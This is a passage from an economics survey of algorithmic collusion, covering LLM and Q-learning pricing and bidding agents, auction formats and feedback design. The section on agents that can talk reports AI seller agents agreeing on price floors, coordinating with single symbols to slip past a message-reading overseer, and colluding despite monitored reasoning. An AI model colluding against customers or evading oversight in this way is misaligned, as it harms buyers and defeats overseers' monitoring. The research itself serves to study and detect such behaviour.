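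The evidence for better coordination comes from a few markets and one modest statistical result. The design also made coordination easier than it would be between independent firms, because a single optimiser used both sellers' records, optimised for their combined profit and wrote one prompt for both. This setup is more like a software vendor advising two competitors than two firms each improving their own agent.

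### Training on market results

Further training changes the model's parameters, so it could in principle teach an agent to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small open models by reinforcement learning. To check for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut.

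What the pricing agent learned depended on its training partner.

- Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup to its cost. Prices ended up near the benchmark, and the agent ignored its rival.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Two copies of this agent then earned 1.5 times the benchmark profit, but neither reacted to a 10 percent cut, so cutting would have paid.
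- Against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price unless a price war stopped it, the agent learned to match the cuts. In the run that Tran and Yu examined most closely, two copies again earned about 1.5 times the benchmark profit. This time each matched a 10 percent cut in full, and the cut lost money.

The last two cases look the same in prices and profits, but a newcomer who undercut would do well against one pair and badly against the other. Even against the matching pair, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

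Tran and Yu test enforcement less strictly than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose audit let a seller deviate for as long as it liked. By the looser test, Q-learning sellers also punish price cuts. The rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the original, and the seller that cut first lost money. For both kinds of agent, "enforced" therefore means only that a one-round price cut is unprofitable.

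The same researchers trained agents to trade an asset whose value they knew and the market maker did not. Heavy trading moves the price against the traders, so a cartel would limit its orders. Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to set their order size to the number the prompt gave as the asset's value. At one level of market liquidity, this earned them about as much as a cartel would earn. They traded the same way with no rival present, so their high profits came from a habit that happened to suit that market.

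### Agents that can talk

A message channel lets agents agree on terms directly, as a human cartel does. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and aiming to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

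When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but reports no price levels or profits. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if competition had pushed prices down to cost, so matching alone doesn't show collusion. The price floors are much better evidence, since competing sellers have no reason to negotiate a floor.

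Sellers don't always gain from being able to talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which five buyers post bids, five sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, since superseded, and sellers could message each other once per round. The researchers also tested the effects of an overseer that read the messages and of a note from a seller's chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins.

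| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and profit pressure | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and profit pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 could clear this market. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, 90, as the competitive price, but comparing prices between conditions is more informative than measuring their distance from 90. Messages brought the sellers' asks closer together and raised the average price somewhat, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Total profit was lower, which suggests that the sellers lost trades by holding out for more, so their attempt to collude may have left them worse off.

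Under oversight, sellers were warned that they would lose their licences if they colluded. Once the overseer gave their messages its highest collusion score, they could send no more than five characters at a time. Some kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. Coordination and prices fell overall, but the overseer made almost no difference to prices when the prompt included the chief executive's note. That note also mentioned that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades, which gave every seller a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did.

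In other tests, described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that someone would watch their behavior or their reasoning generally reduced collusion only marginally. Agents implicitly prompted to collude did so more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, but their written reasoning did not noticeably change. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also argues that overseers cannot rely on agents' written reasoning to detect collusion.

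### Which of the earlier mechanisms appear

Language-model agents rarely retaliate against price cuts. Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained, and judged that only one, based on GPT-5.2, punished them. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have cut its price by only about 37 percent as much. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, which were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues. An agent based on Qwen3-32B also responded to cuts more strongly than a profit-maximising seller would, but so did a version of it that took only the current round into account and so had no reason to punish anyone.

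Fish and colleagues found that each GPT-4 seller's price tended to follow its rival's last price, and inferred that the sellers were retaliating. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in another agent that cared only about the current round, so the pattern is weak evidence of retaliation. Agents also wrote about price wars far more often than they started them. Expecting retaliation can keep them from undercutting a rival that would never retaliate.

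Language-model agents can also keep prices high without threats. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read raw histories with one that read summaries. In one run, the raw-history agent held its price at the maximum for the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and took 66 percent of the profit. As in the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller's failure to respond made high prices profitable for the other. Hiding the raw-history agent's prices from its rival lowered the average price but didn't make the market competitive, because the rival could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. These are single runs, so they show only that this can happen.

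None of these experiments demonstrates spontaneous coupling, which requires running estimates that the learner updates at different rates. A prompted agent instead has fixed parameters and rereads its history each time. Training does bring back the underlying problem, which is that agents seldom try some actions. Tran and Yu's agents could have earned more by answering the persistent undercutter with a price war, but they never learned to do so. In each of nine training runs, they tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, learned this response in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience.

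Language-model agents can also move together simply because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. This similarity can help sellers settle on a common price without talking, but it can also break an arrangement between them. Although the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

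## The choice of auction format

Auctioneers who suspect collusion have long followed the advice to hold a first-price auction, in which bids are sealed and the winner pays its own bid, rather than an ascending (English) auction. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2020), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, describe this advice as the consensus among economists. It assumes that a bidding ring breaks up when its members can profit by cheating. But two Q-learning programs have no agreement to cheat on, and in one set of simulations they paid the seller about a quarter of the competitive price in first-price auctions and the full competitive price in second-price auctions.

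### Why sealed first-price bids break up rings

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 60, and the seller's reserve price is 10. They form a ring and agree that only the bidder who values it at 100 will take part. In an ascending auction, she expects to pay 10. If the bidder who values the painting at 80 cheats and enters, she stays in until he drops out, so he gains nothing. A second-price auction protects her in the same way, because she can bid 100 and still pay only 10 if the others stay out, while a cheat would have to pay 100 to beat her.

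In a first-price auction, the ring's designated winner pays her own bid, so she must bid about 10 to profit from the ring. A cheat who values the item at 80 can then win with a bid of 11 and make 69, and she has no chance to respond. She can protect herself only by bidding about 80, roughly what she would have paid without a ring. In *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, Robinson (1985) concluded that rings are stable in ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, and suggested that this may be why sellers use sealed first-price bids so often.

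*Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) shows that a second-price auction helps a ring even if the member chosen to win is not the one who values the object most. In the example, the bidder with a value of 60 could bid 200. He would still pay only 10 if the others stayed out, and anyone who outbid him would have to pay 200.

Robinson shows that ring members gain nothing by cheating in an ascending auction, but they also lose nothing by it. Hinloopen and colleagues point out that the members who are supposed to stay out can never do worse by bidding up to their own values, and that the ring breaks down in many equilibria of the ascending auction. Collusion can also hold in first-price auctions if the auction repeats and the bidders are patient enough, as Hinloopen and Onderstal note in an experimental study that shares Robinson's title.

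Ascending auctions have a further weakness when several objects are on sale, because bidders can use early bids to send messages and later ones to retaliate. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2000) describes a German sale of ten spectrum licences in 1999. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five licences and 20 million on the other five. Any new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last, and 18.18 plus 10 percent is almost exactly 20. Its rival T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction closed after two rounds with the licences split evenly. A T-Mobil manager said there had been no agreement but that Mannesmann's first bid was "a clear offer". Klemperer thinks tacit collusion is unlikely when only one indivisible object is on sale, since the bidders can't share the gains without side payments.

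His remedy is a hybrid, the Anglo-Dutch auction. The price rises until only two bidders remain, and each then makes a final sealed bid no lower than the current price. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. In a sale of several objects, the sealed stage lets a firm break a tacit deal without fear of retaliation, which makes such deals less attractive. The ascending stage makes the object more likely to go to whoever values it most than in a purely sealed auction. The hybrid also attracts weaker bidders, who might not enter an ascending auction against a rival that was sure to outbid them.

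Klemperer doesn't recommend the hybrid everywhere. He advised on Britain's sale of mobile-phone licences, for which the government first planned an Anglo-Dutch auction because there were four licences and four established operators. When a fifth licence became available, the government ran an ascending auction instead. No bidder could win more than one licence, so bidders had no way to divide the market, and at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, which encouraged entry.

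### Registration and disclosure

Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, show that whether ascending and second-price auctions are equally vulnerable to bidding rings depends on how bidders register and what the auctioneer reveals. Economists had usually treated the two formats as equally vulnerable. The paper considers a ring in which a member pays the others only if it wins the auction, so the ring has to know who won. Many prosecuted rings have worked this way.

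If the auctioneer lets people bid under anonymous numbers, a ring member can register twice and tell the ring about only one of his numbers. He claims to value the object more than anyone else, so that the others stay out, and then wins with the secret number and pays the ring nothing. In a second-price auction, the others can't stop him. In an ascending auction that displays the leader's number, they can keep bidding whenever they don't recognise the leader, so he gains nothing from his second number.

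The table shows whether such a ring can capture the whole gain from collusion, assuming that the auctioneer announces the winner's number.

| Format | Bidders' names public | Only their numbers public | Neither public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending, leader's number shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending, leader's number hidden | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Second-price | Yes | Usually not | No |

A bidding ring usually cannot rig a second-price auction with secret registration, but it can if it includes every bidder or if outsiders can prove which bidder numbers are theirs. This format is therefore harder to rig than an ascending auction that shows who is leading.

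Secrecy fails as a defence against a ring that can collect payments from losing members as well as the winner, and Marshall and Marx expect it to do little against large cartels whose members deal with each other in many other ways. It works by disrupting payments within the ring, so this part of the case for secrecy doesn't apply to learning programs that keep bids low without paying each other.

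### What people do in the laboratory

Hinloopen and colleagues tested Robinson's argument with groups of three students. They told all three students each other's values and recommended that only the one with the highest value bid, but anyone could ignore the recommendation. At least one of the other two bid anyway in 92 percent of first-price auctions and 68 percent of ascending ones, so rings held about four times as often in the ascending format. On average, the seller collected 98 percent of the second-highest value in the first-price format and 58 percent in the ascending format. The first-price format was less efficient, however, as the student who valued the object most won 78 percent of those auctions, compared with 93 percent of ascending ones. In a second study, the same three students stayed together throughout, and rings broke down at the same rates.

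Most other experiments have found less difference between the formats. Hu, Offerman and Onderstal (2011), in *Fighting collusion in auctions*, tested whether the format affects people's willingness to form a ring when nobody can cheat on it afterwards. In one part of the experiment, three strong bidders had values between 70 and 120 and three weak bidders had values between 0 and 50. If all three strong bidders voted to form a ring, they paid a fee and then bid among themselves for the right to be the only strong bidder in the auction.

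In theory, this ring is worth less in a first-price auction than in an ascending one. In a first-price auction, the remaining strong bidder has to bid about 50 to be sure of beating the weak bidders, but in an ascending auction he pays only the highest weak value, which averages 37.5. The researchers also tried the Amsterdam auction, in which the last two bidders make sealed bids and both receive a bonus that grows with the lower bid. The bonus gives a weak bidder a reason to push the price up even if he expects to lose. The figures below come from slides by Hu and colleagues.

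| Format | Rings formed | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 56 | 70.9 |
| Ascending | 53 | 68.0 |
| Amsterdam | 40 | 76.8 |

The first-price format did no better than the ascending one at discouraging rings. The ring's bidder paid more in the first-price format, about 50 on average against 41 in the ascending one, but the amount varied much less. Hu and colleagues suggest that bidders liked this predictability.

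Hinloopen and colleagues observe that Robinson's argument depends on ring members being able to cheat, so it doesn't apply to rings whose members can't. That can't explain every null result, because Hinloopen and Onderstal let people cheat and still found no difference between the formats in how often they colluded openly or broke an agreement. The first-price format therefore has a real advantage against human rings in simple settings, but not a dependable one.

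People rarely collude in either format without talking to each other. Hinloopen and colleagues report that when participants in experiments without communication depart from the competitive benchmark, they usually bid too much.

### Q-learning bidders

Bidding programs can bid far too little without communicating. Banchio and Skrzypacz had two memoryless Q-learning programs compete for an object worth 1 to both, each choosing from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. The discount factor was 0.99 and the learning rate 0.05. The programs' estimates of what each bid would earn started unrealistically high, so they tried every bid early on, and the exploration rate then fell from 2.5 percent towards zero. The researchers ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run.

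In the second-price format, both programs ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive benchmark, in every run that settled. In the first-price format, they also ended up with equal bids, but the bids varied widely between runs and the seller's average revenue was only 0.24. Each bidder earned 0.38 per auction, for a collusion index of about 0.79. When the researchers kept exploration at a constant 0.1 percent for 100 million auctions, the first-price bidders kept moving between pairs of bids but still spent most of their time at low ones, so the low bids were not simply a result of the programs ending exploration too early.

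The theory of repeated games predicts almost no gap between the formats. Suppose two rational bidders both bid 0.05 and win half the time, so that each earns 0.475 per round on average. If either bids more, both bid 0.95 in every later round and earn 0.025 each. In a first-price auction, a cheat bids 0.10 and earns 0.90 once. With δ as the discount factor, cheating doesn't pay if

0.475/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.90 + 0.025δ/(1 − δ),

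which simplifies to δ ≥ 17/35, or about 0.49. In a second-price auction, the cheat pays the rival's bid of 0.05 and earns 0.95. Replacing 0.90 with 0.95 gives δ ≥ 19/37, or about 0.51. Collusion is very slightly easier to sustain in the first-price format, but a discount factor of 0.99 is far above both thresholds.

Rational bidders could also take turns to win, and in theory the first-price format resists this better. In a second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 while the other bids 0.05. The winner pays 0.05, and a bidder who cheated would have to match the bid of 0.95 and would earn almost nothing. The scheme works at any discount factor above 1/37, or about 0.03. The equivalent scheme in a first-price auction needs a discount factor of about 0.63, because the winner has to bid low to make a profit and a low bid is easy to beat. This is Robinson's argument applied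 to repeated auctions. But memoryless programs can neither take turns nor punish a higher bid, so any difference between the two formats for these bidders must come from how they learn.

### Winning by one step

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested four possible explanations. The most obvious was that a second-price auction has a dominant strategy, which learning programs might find more easily. To check this, they ran auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. Giving the winner's own bid any weight removes the dominant strategy, and the best reply to a low bid is then to bid one step more. The programs still always reached the competitive outcome when the price was close to the losing bid, and reached it less often as the winner's own bid gained weight. If dominance were the reason, competition should have disappeared as soon as the winner's own bid had any weight.

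Profitable experiments might also be rarer in first-price auctions. When both programs bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average. If one then bids higher, it doubles its earnings in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction it earns more only with bids from 0.40 to 0.65. A program that explores at random in a first-price auction will therefore often try a higher bid and earn less. Limiting the programs to exploring one step above or below their current bid removed this difference, but the results hardly changed.

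Another possible explanation is that programs in second-price auctions never came across collusion. To test this, the researchers started both programs with estimates that favoured a bid of 0.40, and raised the exploration rate so that they could move away from it. The second-price bidders went back to competing, while the first-price bidders kept their bids low.

The remaining explanation is about what a program learns after it outbids its rival. Suppose programs A and B both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each earns 0.35 on average.

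1. A explores and finds that 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. A bid of 0.80 would also win every time but would earn only 0.20, so A learns to win by a single step.
2. B now loses at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls, and it starts trying others.
3. If B arrives at 0.35 as well, each program wins half the time and earns 0.325. That is less than both used to earn at 0.30.
4. A's estimate for 0.30 still reflects the time when both programs bid it, so A is drawn back there. If B happens to try lower bids at about the same time, the two return to 0.30 or go lower.

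In a second-price auction, A would pay 0.30 whether it bid 0.35 or 0.80, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller increase. If it settles at 0.80, B has to bid at least that much to win again, and their bids next meet at a much higher price. The programs also have no way to return to low bids, because when B lowers its bid from 0.95, A's payment falls automatically and A has no reason to lower its own bid. In a first-price auction, A would gain by following B down and stopping one step above it.

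To test this account, Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial pull towards low bids. With some probability, a program chose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to that of its best bid. Bids then tended to end up below the benchmark in both second-price and first-price auctions, though the two formats still differed somewhat. This shows that a downward pull is enough to suppress bids, but not that the natural pull in first-price auctions explains the whole gap. They call the evidence highly suggestive. The weighted-average auctions also support the account, since the reward for winning by a small margin grows with the weight on the winner's own bid.

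Making winners pay their own bids thus breaks up human rings but helps these programs keep bids low. Under this rule, a human cheat can profit by bidding slightly more than a ring member who is counting on a low price, and the ring collapses because its members foresee this. Q-learners also outbid each other repeatedly, but only by a step at a time, and this doesn't cause any agreement to collapse. Their bids fall again because of an outdated estimate, as in spontaneous coupling, which is why telling bidders the winning bid can restore competition.

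The same account explains why revenue averages 0.24 rather than 0.05. After a disturbance, the two programs have to return to equal bids while both are still experimenting. A bid of 0.05 wins only about 5 percent of the time against a rival bidding at random, so it appears to earn almost nothing. When the researchers added bids of zero and below, which amount to staying out of the auction, a bid of 0.05 won almost 30 percent of the time against random bidding, and the programs settled on the lowest positive bids more often.

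### Other bidding software

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) shows that the right auction format depends on the bidding software, so the results above are not enough reason for a seller to switch to second-price auctions. Rawat ran six simulated experiments with a factorial design, which varies many settings at once in planned combinations to isolate the average effect of each. The settings included the auction format, the number of bidders, the reserve price and the details of the learning algorithm. Each experiment had hundreds of trials, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial.

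The table shows the revenue gain from having the larger number of bidders instead of the smaller, as a share of average revenue, and which auction format raised more revenue.

| Bidding software | Effect of more bidders | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 11% | Negligible difference |
| Q-learning, values partly dependent on rivals' information | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
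| Contextual bandit (LinUCB) | 29% | Second-price |
| Contextual bandit (Thompson sampling) | Smaller, but still the largest effect | Second-price |
| Budget pacing (dual-variable) | 27% | First-price |
| Budget pacing (PI controller) | 18% | First-price |

The top row seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, who also used Q-learning bidders with constant values. The type of algorithm therefore can't explain the disagreement, but the range of settings probably can. Banchio and Skrzypacz's 0.24 comes from one deliberately simple configuration, while Rawat's figure is an average over many. In some of Rawat's trials, the programs updated their estimates for all bids after every auction, and Banchio and Skrzypacz had found that such programs bid almost competitively in first-price auctions. Rawat also varied the discount factor and the number of bidders, and each trial was at most a tenth as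 long as one of Banchio and Skrzypacz's runs. A large gap in some configurations can nearly disappear in such an average. Low bids in first-price auctions are therefore a serious risk with certain Q-learning programs, but they shouldn't be expected from Q-learning in general.

*Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game* also suggests that paying the winner its own bid can be safe from collusion. It models public tenders in which reinforcement learners bid and the lowest offer wins the contract, the procurement version of a first-price auction. The rule generally resisted tacit coordination that nobody had built into the bidders. When coordination occurred, it depended heavily on self-reinforcing trends. This seems closer to the drift between low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations than to a cartel that punishes cheats, though the two models differ too much to compare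 directly.

Rawat's table also covers contextual bandits, programs that use information about the current auction to predict what each bid will earn. LinUCB favours bids whose payoff could be high given the uncertainty in the prediction, and Thompson sampling chooses bids in proportion to how likely they are to be best. Second-price auctions brought in more revenue with both algorithms. Rational bidders would have paid the same on average in either format, so the difference comes from how these programs learn.

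Budget-pacing programs instead scale an advertiser's bids up or down so that its budget lasts for the whole campaign. Rawat notes that the main bidding systems on large auction platforms work this way, and these are the programs for which first-price auctions raised more revenue. Rawat treats the simulations as black boxes and doesn't look for the cause. One plausible reason is that a pacing program responds to how fast it is spending, not to how narrowly it won, so it doesn't lower its bid to one step above its rival's, and in a first-price auction it pays its full bid.

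Budget tightness had the largest effect on revenue in the pacing experiments, larger than that of the auction format. Low bids from a program that is rationing its budget can look just like collusion in revenue data. A seller who responded to them by switching to second-price auctions, as the Q-learning results would suggest, would lose revenue. Google made the opposite switch in its display-advertising auctions in 2019, from second-price to first-price. That would make sense if most of the bidders were pacing their budgets, but it would be risky if they were learning like Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs.

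## What participants are told after each round

Telling simple learning programs more after each round can reduce collusion. In a first-price auction, Q-learning bidders pay about a quarter of the competitive price when they aren't told the winning bid, and nearly all of it when they are. This runs against the usual advice to auctioneers, which is to reveal as little as possible so that a cartel can't tell who cheated.

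### Why secrecy hurts a cartel

In 1996 and 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold well over a thousand mobile-phone licences in one simultaneous auction, and published every bid and bidder's name after each round. Klemperer describes how US West used the published bids to warn off McLeod, its rival for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid 313,378 and 62,378 dollars for two licences in Iowa on which McLeod had been leading unopposed. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to the Rochester licence, and stopped bidding for it. McLeod then outbid US West in Iowa, so US West never had to pay the two bids it had made as a threat.

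Mercury PCS tagged its bids in Texas in the same way, and in 1997 the FCC fined it 650,000 dollars. The FCC cancelled the fine a year later because its rules had not clearly banned the practice. Cramton and Schwartz studied the whole auction and found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but these bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. The FCC later made bidders choose from a short list of amounts, which left no spare digits for messages. In its 2008 sale of 700 MHz licences, it also withheld bidders' names until the bidding had closed.

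Publishing prices can help sellers collude even when they send each other no messages. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to give customers confidential discounts. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping to strengthen competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, who studied the case in 1997, found that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. The most likely reason is that a firm could no longer offer a discount without its rivals finding out.

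### Learning the winning bid

Banchio and Skrzypacz found average revenue of 0.24 in first-price auctions where a bidder learned only whether it had won. With counterfactual feedback, a bidder also learns its rival's bid, so it can work out what each of its other possible bids would have earned and update all its estimates.

In the earlier example, two bidders moved up from 0.30 to 0.35. Each still estimates that a bid of 0.30 earns 0.35, but now earns only 0.325 on average. For simplicity, the learning rate here is 0.1, the bidders give future auctions no weight, and a tie counts as half a win. Each bidder's current estimates are 0.40 for a bid of 0.35 and 0.30 for a bid of 0.40. The table shows how one more auction, in which both bid 0.35, changes a bidder's estimates.

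| Bid | Payoff against a bid of 0.35 | Old estimate | New estimate without feedback | New estimate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.330 |

Without feedback, the estimate for a bid of 0.35 drifts down towards 0.325. After eleven auctions it is below the old estimate for 0.30, and the bidder goes back to 0.30. With feedback, the estimate for 0.30 drops below 0.325 after one auction and keeps falling, so the bidder has no reason to return. The estimate for 0.40 rises and is the highest of the three after three auctions, so the bidder moves up to 0.40.

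Giving weight to the future would not change this. A bidder that uses feedback to update all its estimates together adds the same future value to each, so it ranks bids only by what each would have earned in the current auction. This short-sightedness benefits the seller.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 500 simulations with this feedback and their usual settings. Bids rose one step at a time and settled at about 0.90. When both bidders bid 0.90, each earns 0.05 on average. A bid of 0.95 would win every time but also earn 0.05, so neither gains by bidding more. Allowing smaller bid steps brings bids closer to the full value. Occasionally both bidders moved to lower bids at the same time while experimenting, but their bids soon rose again.

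Google began telling bidders the "minimum bid to win" when it switched to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their simulated result that such information raises bids. Google's decision shows that a large auctioneer thought the information worth giving, but not that bids rose because of it. The simulated effect also depends on the software using the number to update its estimate of what every possible bid would earn, and real bidding software may ignore the number or use it differently.

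### The least an operator can reveal

A cartel can also use the information that learners receive, so Banchio and Mantegazza look for the smallest amount that still lets learners compete. They consider *strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which participants report private information, such as how much they value an object, and reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. Some participants are learners, and the others report truthfully. The mechanism is *learning-robust* if every learner eventually ranks the truthful report highest and continues to do so.

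After each round, the operator sends each learner a message about what the others reported. The message must be detailed enough for the learner to work out the outcome of any report it could have made. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that every strategy-proof mechanism has a feedback policy that makes it learning-robust, because the operator can always reveal all the reports. The learner can then update its estimates for all actions at the same rate, which prevents spontaneous coupling and leads it to the dominant strategy.

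They also prove that the most private policy of this kind is to show the learner a menu, a list of the outcomes it could have obtained given what the others reported. If an operator tried to reveal less by sending the same message in two situations with different menus, some report would have led to different outcomes in the two situations, and the learner couldn't tell which it would have got. If two situations have the same menu, the learner doesn't need to know which one occurred.

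In a second-price auction, the menu is a single price. Say a learner values an object at 80 but bids 60, and its rivals bid 70, 55 and 40. It could have bought the object for 70 or gone without it, so the operator tells it the price was 70. The learner can then calculate that any bid above 70 would have earned 10 and any bid below 70 would have earned nothing. It isn't told about the bids of 55 and 40, or who bid 70.

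Menus stay short in more complicated auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza give the example of a search engine that sells two advertising slots, one bringing 100 clicks and the other 80. It uses a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Suppose the three highest bids per click are 9, 7 and 4. The top bidder pays 4 for each of 80 clicks and 7 for each of the other 20, or 460 in total, and the second bidder pays 320. However many bidders there are, a losing bidder needs to know only the two winning bids. From these it can work out that the second slot would have cost it 560 and the first 740.

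With only two bidders, though, the menu price in a second-price auction is the rival's bid, so even the most private policy reveals it. The theorem also assumes that each message is private, and it doesn't cover first-price auctions, which are not strategy-proof. The evidence for Google's auctions therefore comes from the simulations.

Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant in a second-price auction, so the guarantee also requires the other participants to keep trying every bid occasionally. If a bidder values an object at 60 and its only rival always bids 70, it earns nothing whether it bids 20 or 60. Feedback therefore gives the bidder no reason to prefer 60, although the seller would earn 40 more from that bid.

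### Sellers who estimate demand

Knowing rivals' prices can make sellers compete harder even if they don't use Q-learning. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers who use past sales to estimate how demand depends on price, charge the price that looks most profitable, and add small random changes to keep learning. *Informed* sellers include their rivals' prices in the estimate, while *oblivious* sellers use only their own.

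In the two-seller example, sellers have no costs, and each seller's average demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is about 1.56 and the collusive price about 2.08. In three simulated runs of 10,000 rounds with oblivious sellers, prices ended near the competitive level in one run, near the collusive level in another, and between the two in the third.

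Sellers that ignore their rivals can end up charging collusive prices. Suppose two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. When an oblivious seller raises its price by 1, it loses 1 unit of demand because of its own price but gains 0.4 because of its rival's, so it concludes that demand falls by only 0.6. The best price for a seller facing demand of 2.5 − 0.6p is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, which is the collusive price. The sellers reach this price without threatening or following each other, because each mistakes the effect of its rival's price changes for its customers' willingness to accept higher prices.

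Wu and Zeevi prove that oblivious sellers reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting enough, but the constant experimentation reduces their revenue. Informed sellers reach it without that loss, and in a mixed market they earn more than oblivious ones. A seller that can see its rivals' prices therefore has good reason to use them, and in this market doing so benefits customers.

### Learners with memory

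These results all come from programs that don't retaliate. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders who are told the winning bid might switch to programs that remember recent bids, and could then use the feedback to collude, for example by taking turns winning.

Menus don't solve this problem, because they show what each action would have earned in the current round but not how rivals would have reacted in the next. A program that remembers the last round's bids can learn to expect such reactions, and may accept a lower payoff now to avoid a bidding war. The danger comes from combining memory with concern for future payoffs. Memory alone doesn't cause it, since Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers some programs that remember past prices.

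Hiding rivals' actions does not always prevent collusion, because Q-learners with memory can keep profits high with little information. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, simulated two firms that choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. The price equals a demand level, randomly set at 290 or 310, minus the firms' total output. Each firm produces 100 at the competitive benchmark and would produce 75 in a perfect cartel.

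If both firms produce 75 when demand is low, the price is 140. It is also 140 if demand is high and one firm cheats by producing 95, so the other firm can't tell from the price which happened. About a third of the possible prices were ambiguous in this way.

The firms still earned well above the competitive level, though less than a perfect cartel, and their profits fell as the price became less informative. When the price dropped far enough, whether from cheating or an unlucky fall in demand, both firms raised output sharply and then returned to their old levels over several rounds. Each firm remembered only the last price, so it couldn't count the rounds of a price war and had to infer from that price how far the war had gone.

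Calzolari and colleagues interpret these episodes as punishment. But the evidence resembles the drop and recovery in their earlier experiment, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found to be a poor sign of punishment. The high profits are therefore better established than the reason for them. An operator who hides individual actions reduces collusion among such programs but does not prevent it.

### Better-informed bidders in search advertising

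Search engines sell several advertising positions at a time, often in a generalized second-price auction, where higher bids get better positions and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulates six of these auctions with programs that remember everyone's previous bids.

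The study compared three kinds of bidder. Basic Q-learners started with only their own value for a click. Better-informed Q-learners started with estimates of what each bid would earn against opponents who bid at random. The third kind, neural networks, learned after each round which bids would have earned the most against their rivals' actual bids. The table shows the seller's average revenue. The benchmark is the equilibrium with the lowest revenue among those in which no advertiser would prefer the position above at the price its occupant pays.

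| Auction | Benchmark | Basic Q-learners | Better-informed Q-learners | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 1 position | 2 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 2.07 |
| 3 bidders, 2 positions | 10 | 9.15 | 8.99 | 10.46 |
| 5 bidders, 4 positions | 96 | 98.06 | 89.67 | 90.82 |
| 4 bidders, 3 positions | 390 | 403.6 | 370.3 | 344.3 |
| 3 bidders, one position far better | 990 | 884.7 | 857.3 | 827.2 |
| 3 bidders with similar values | 43 | 52.36 | 39.63 | 37.59 |

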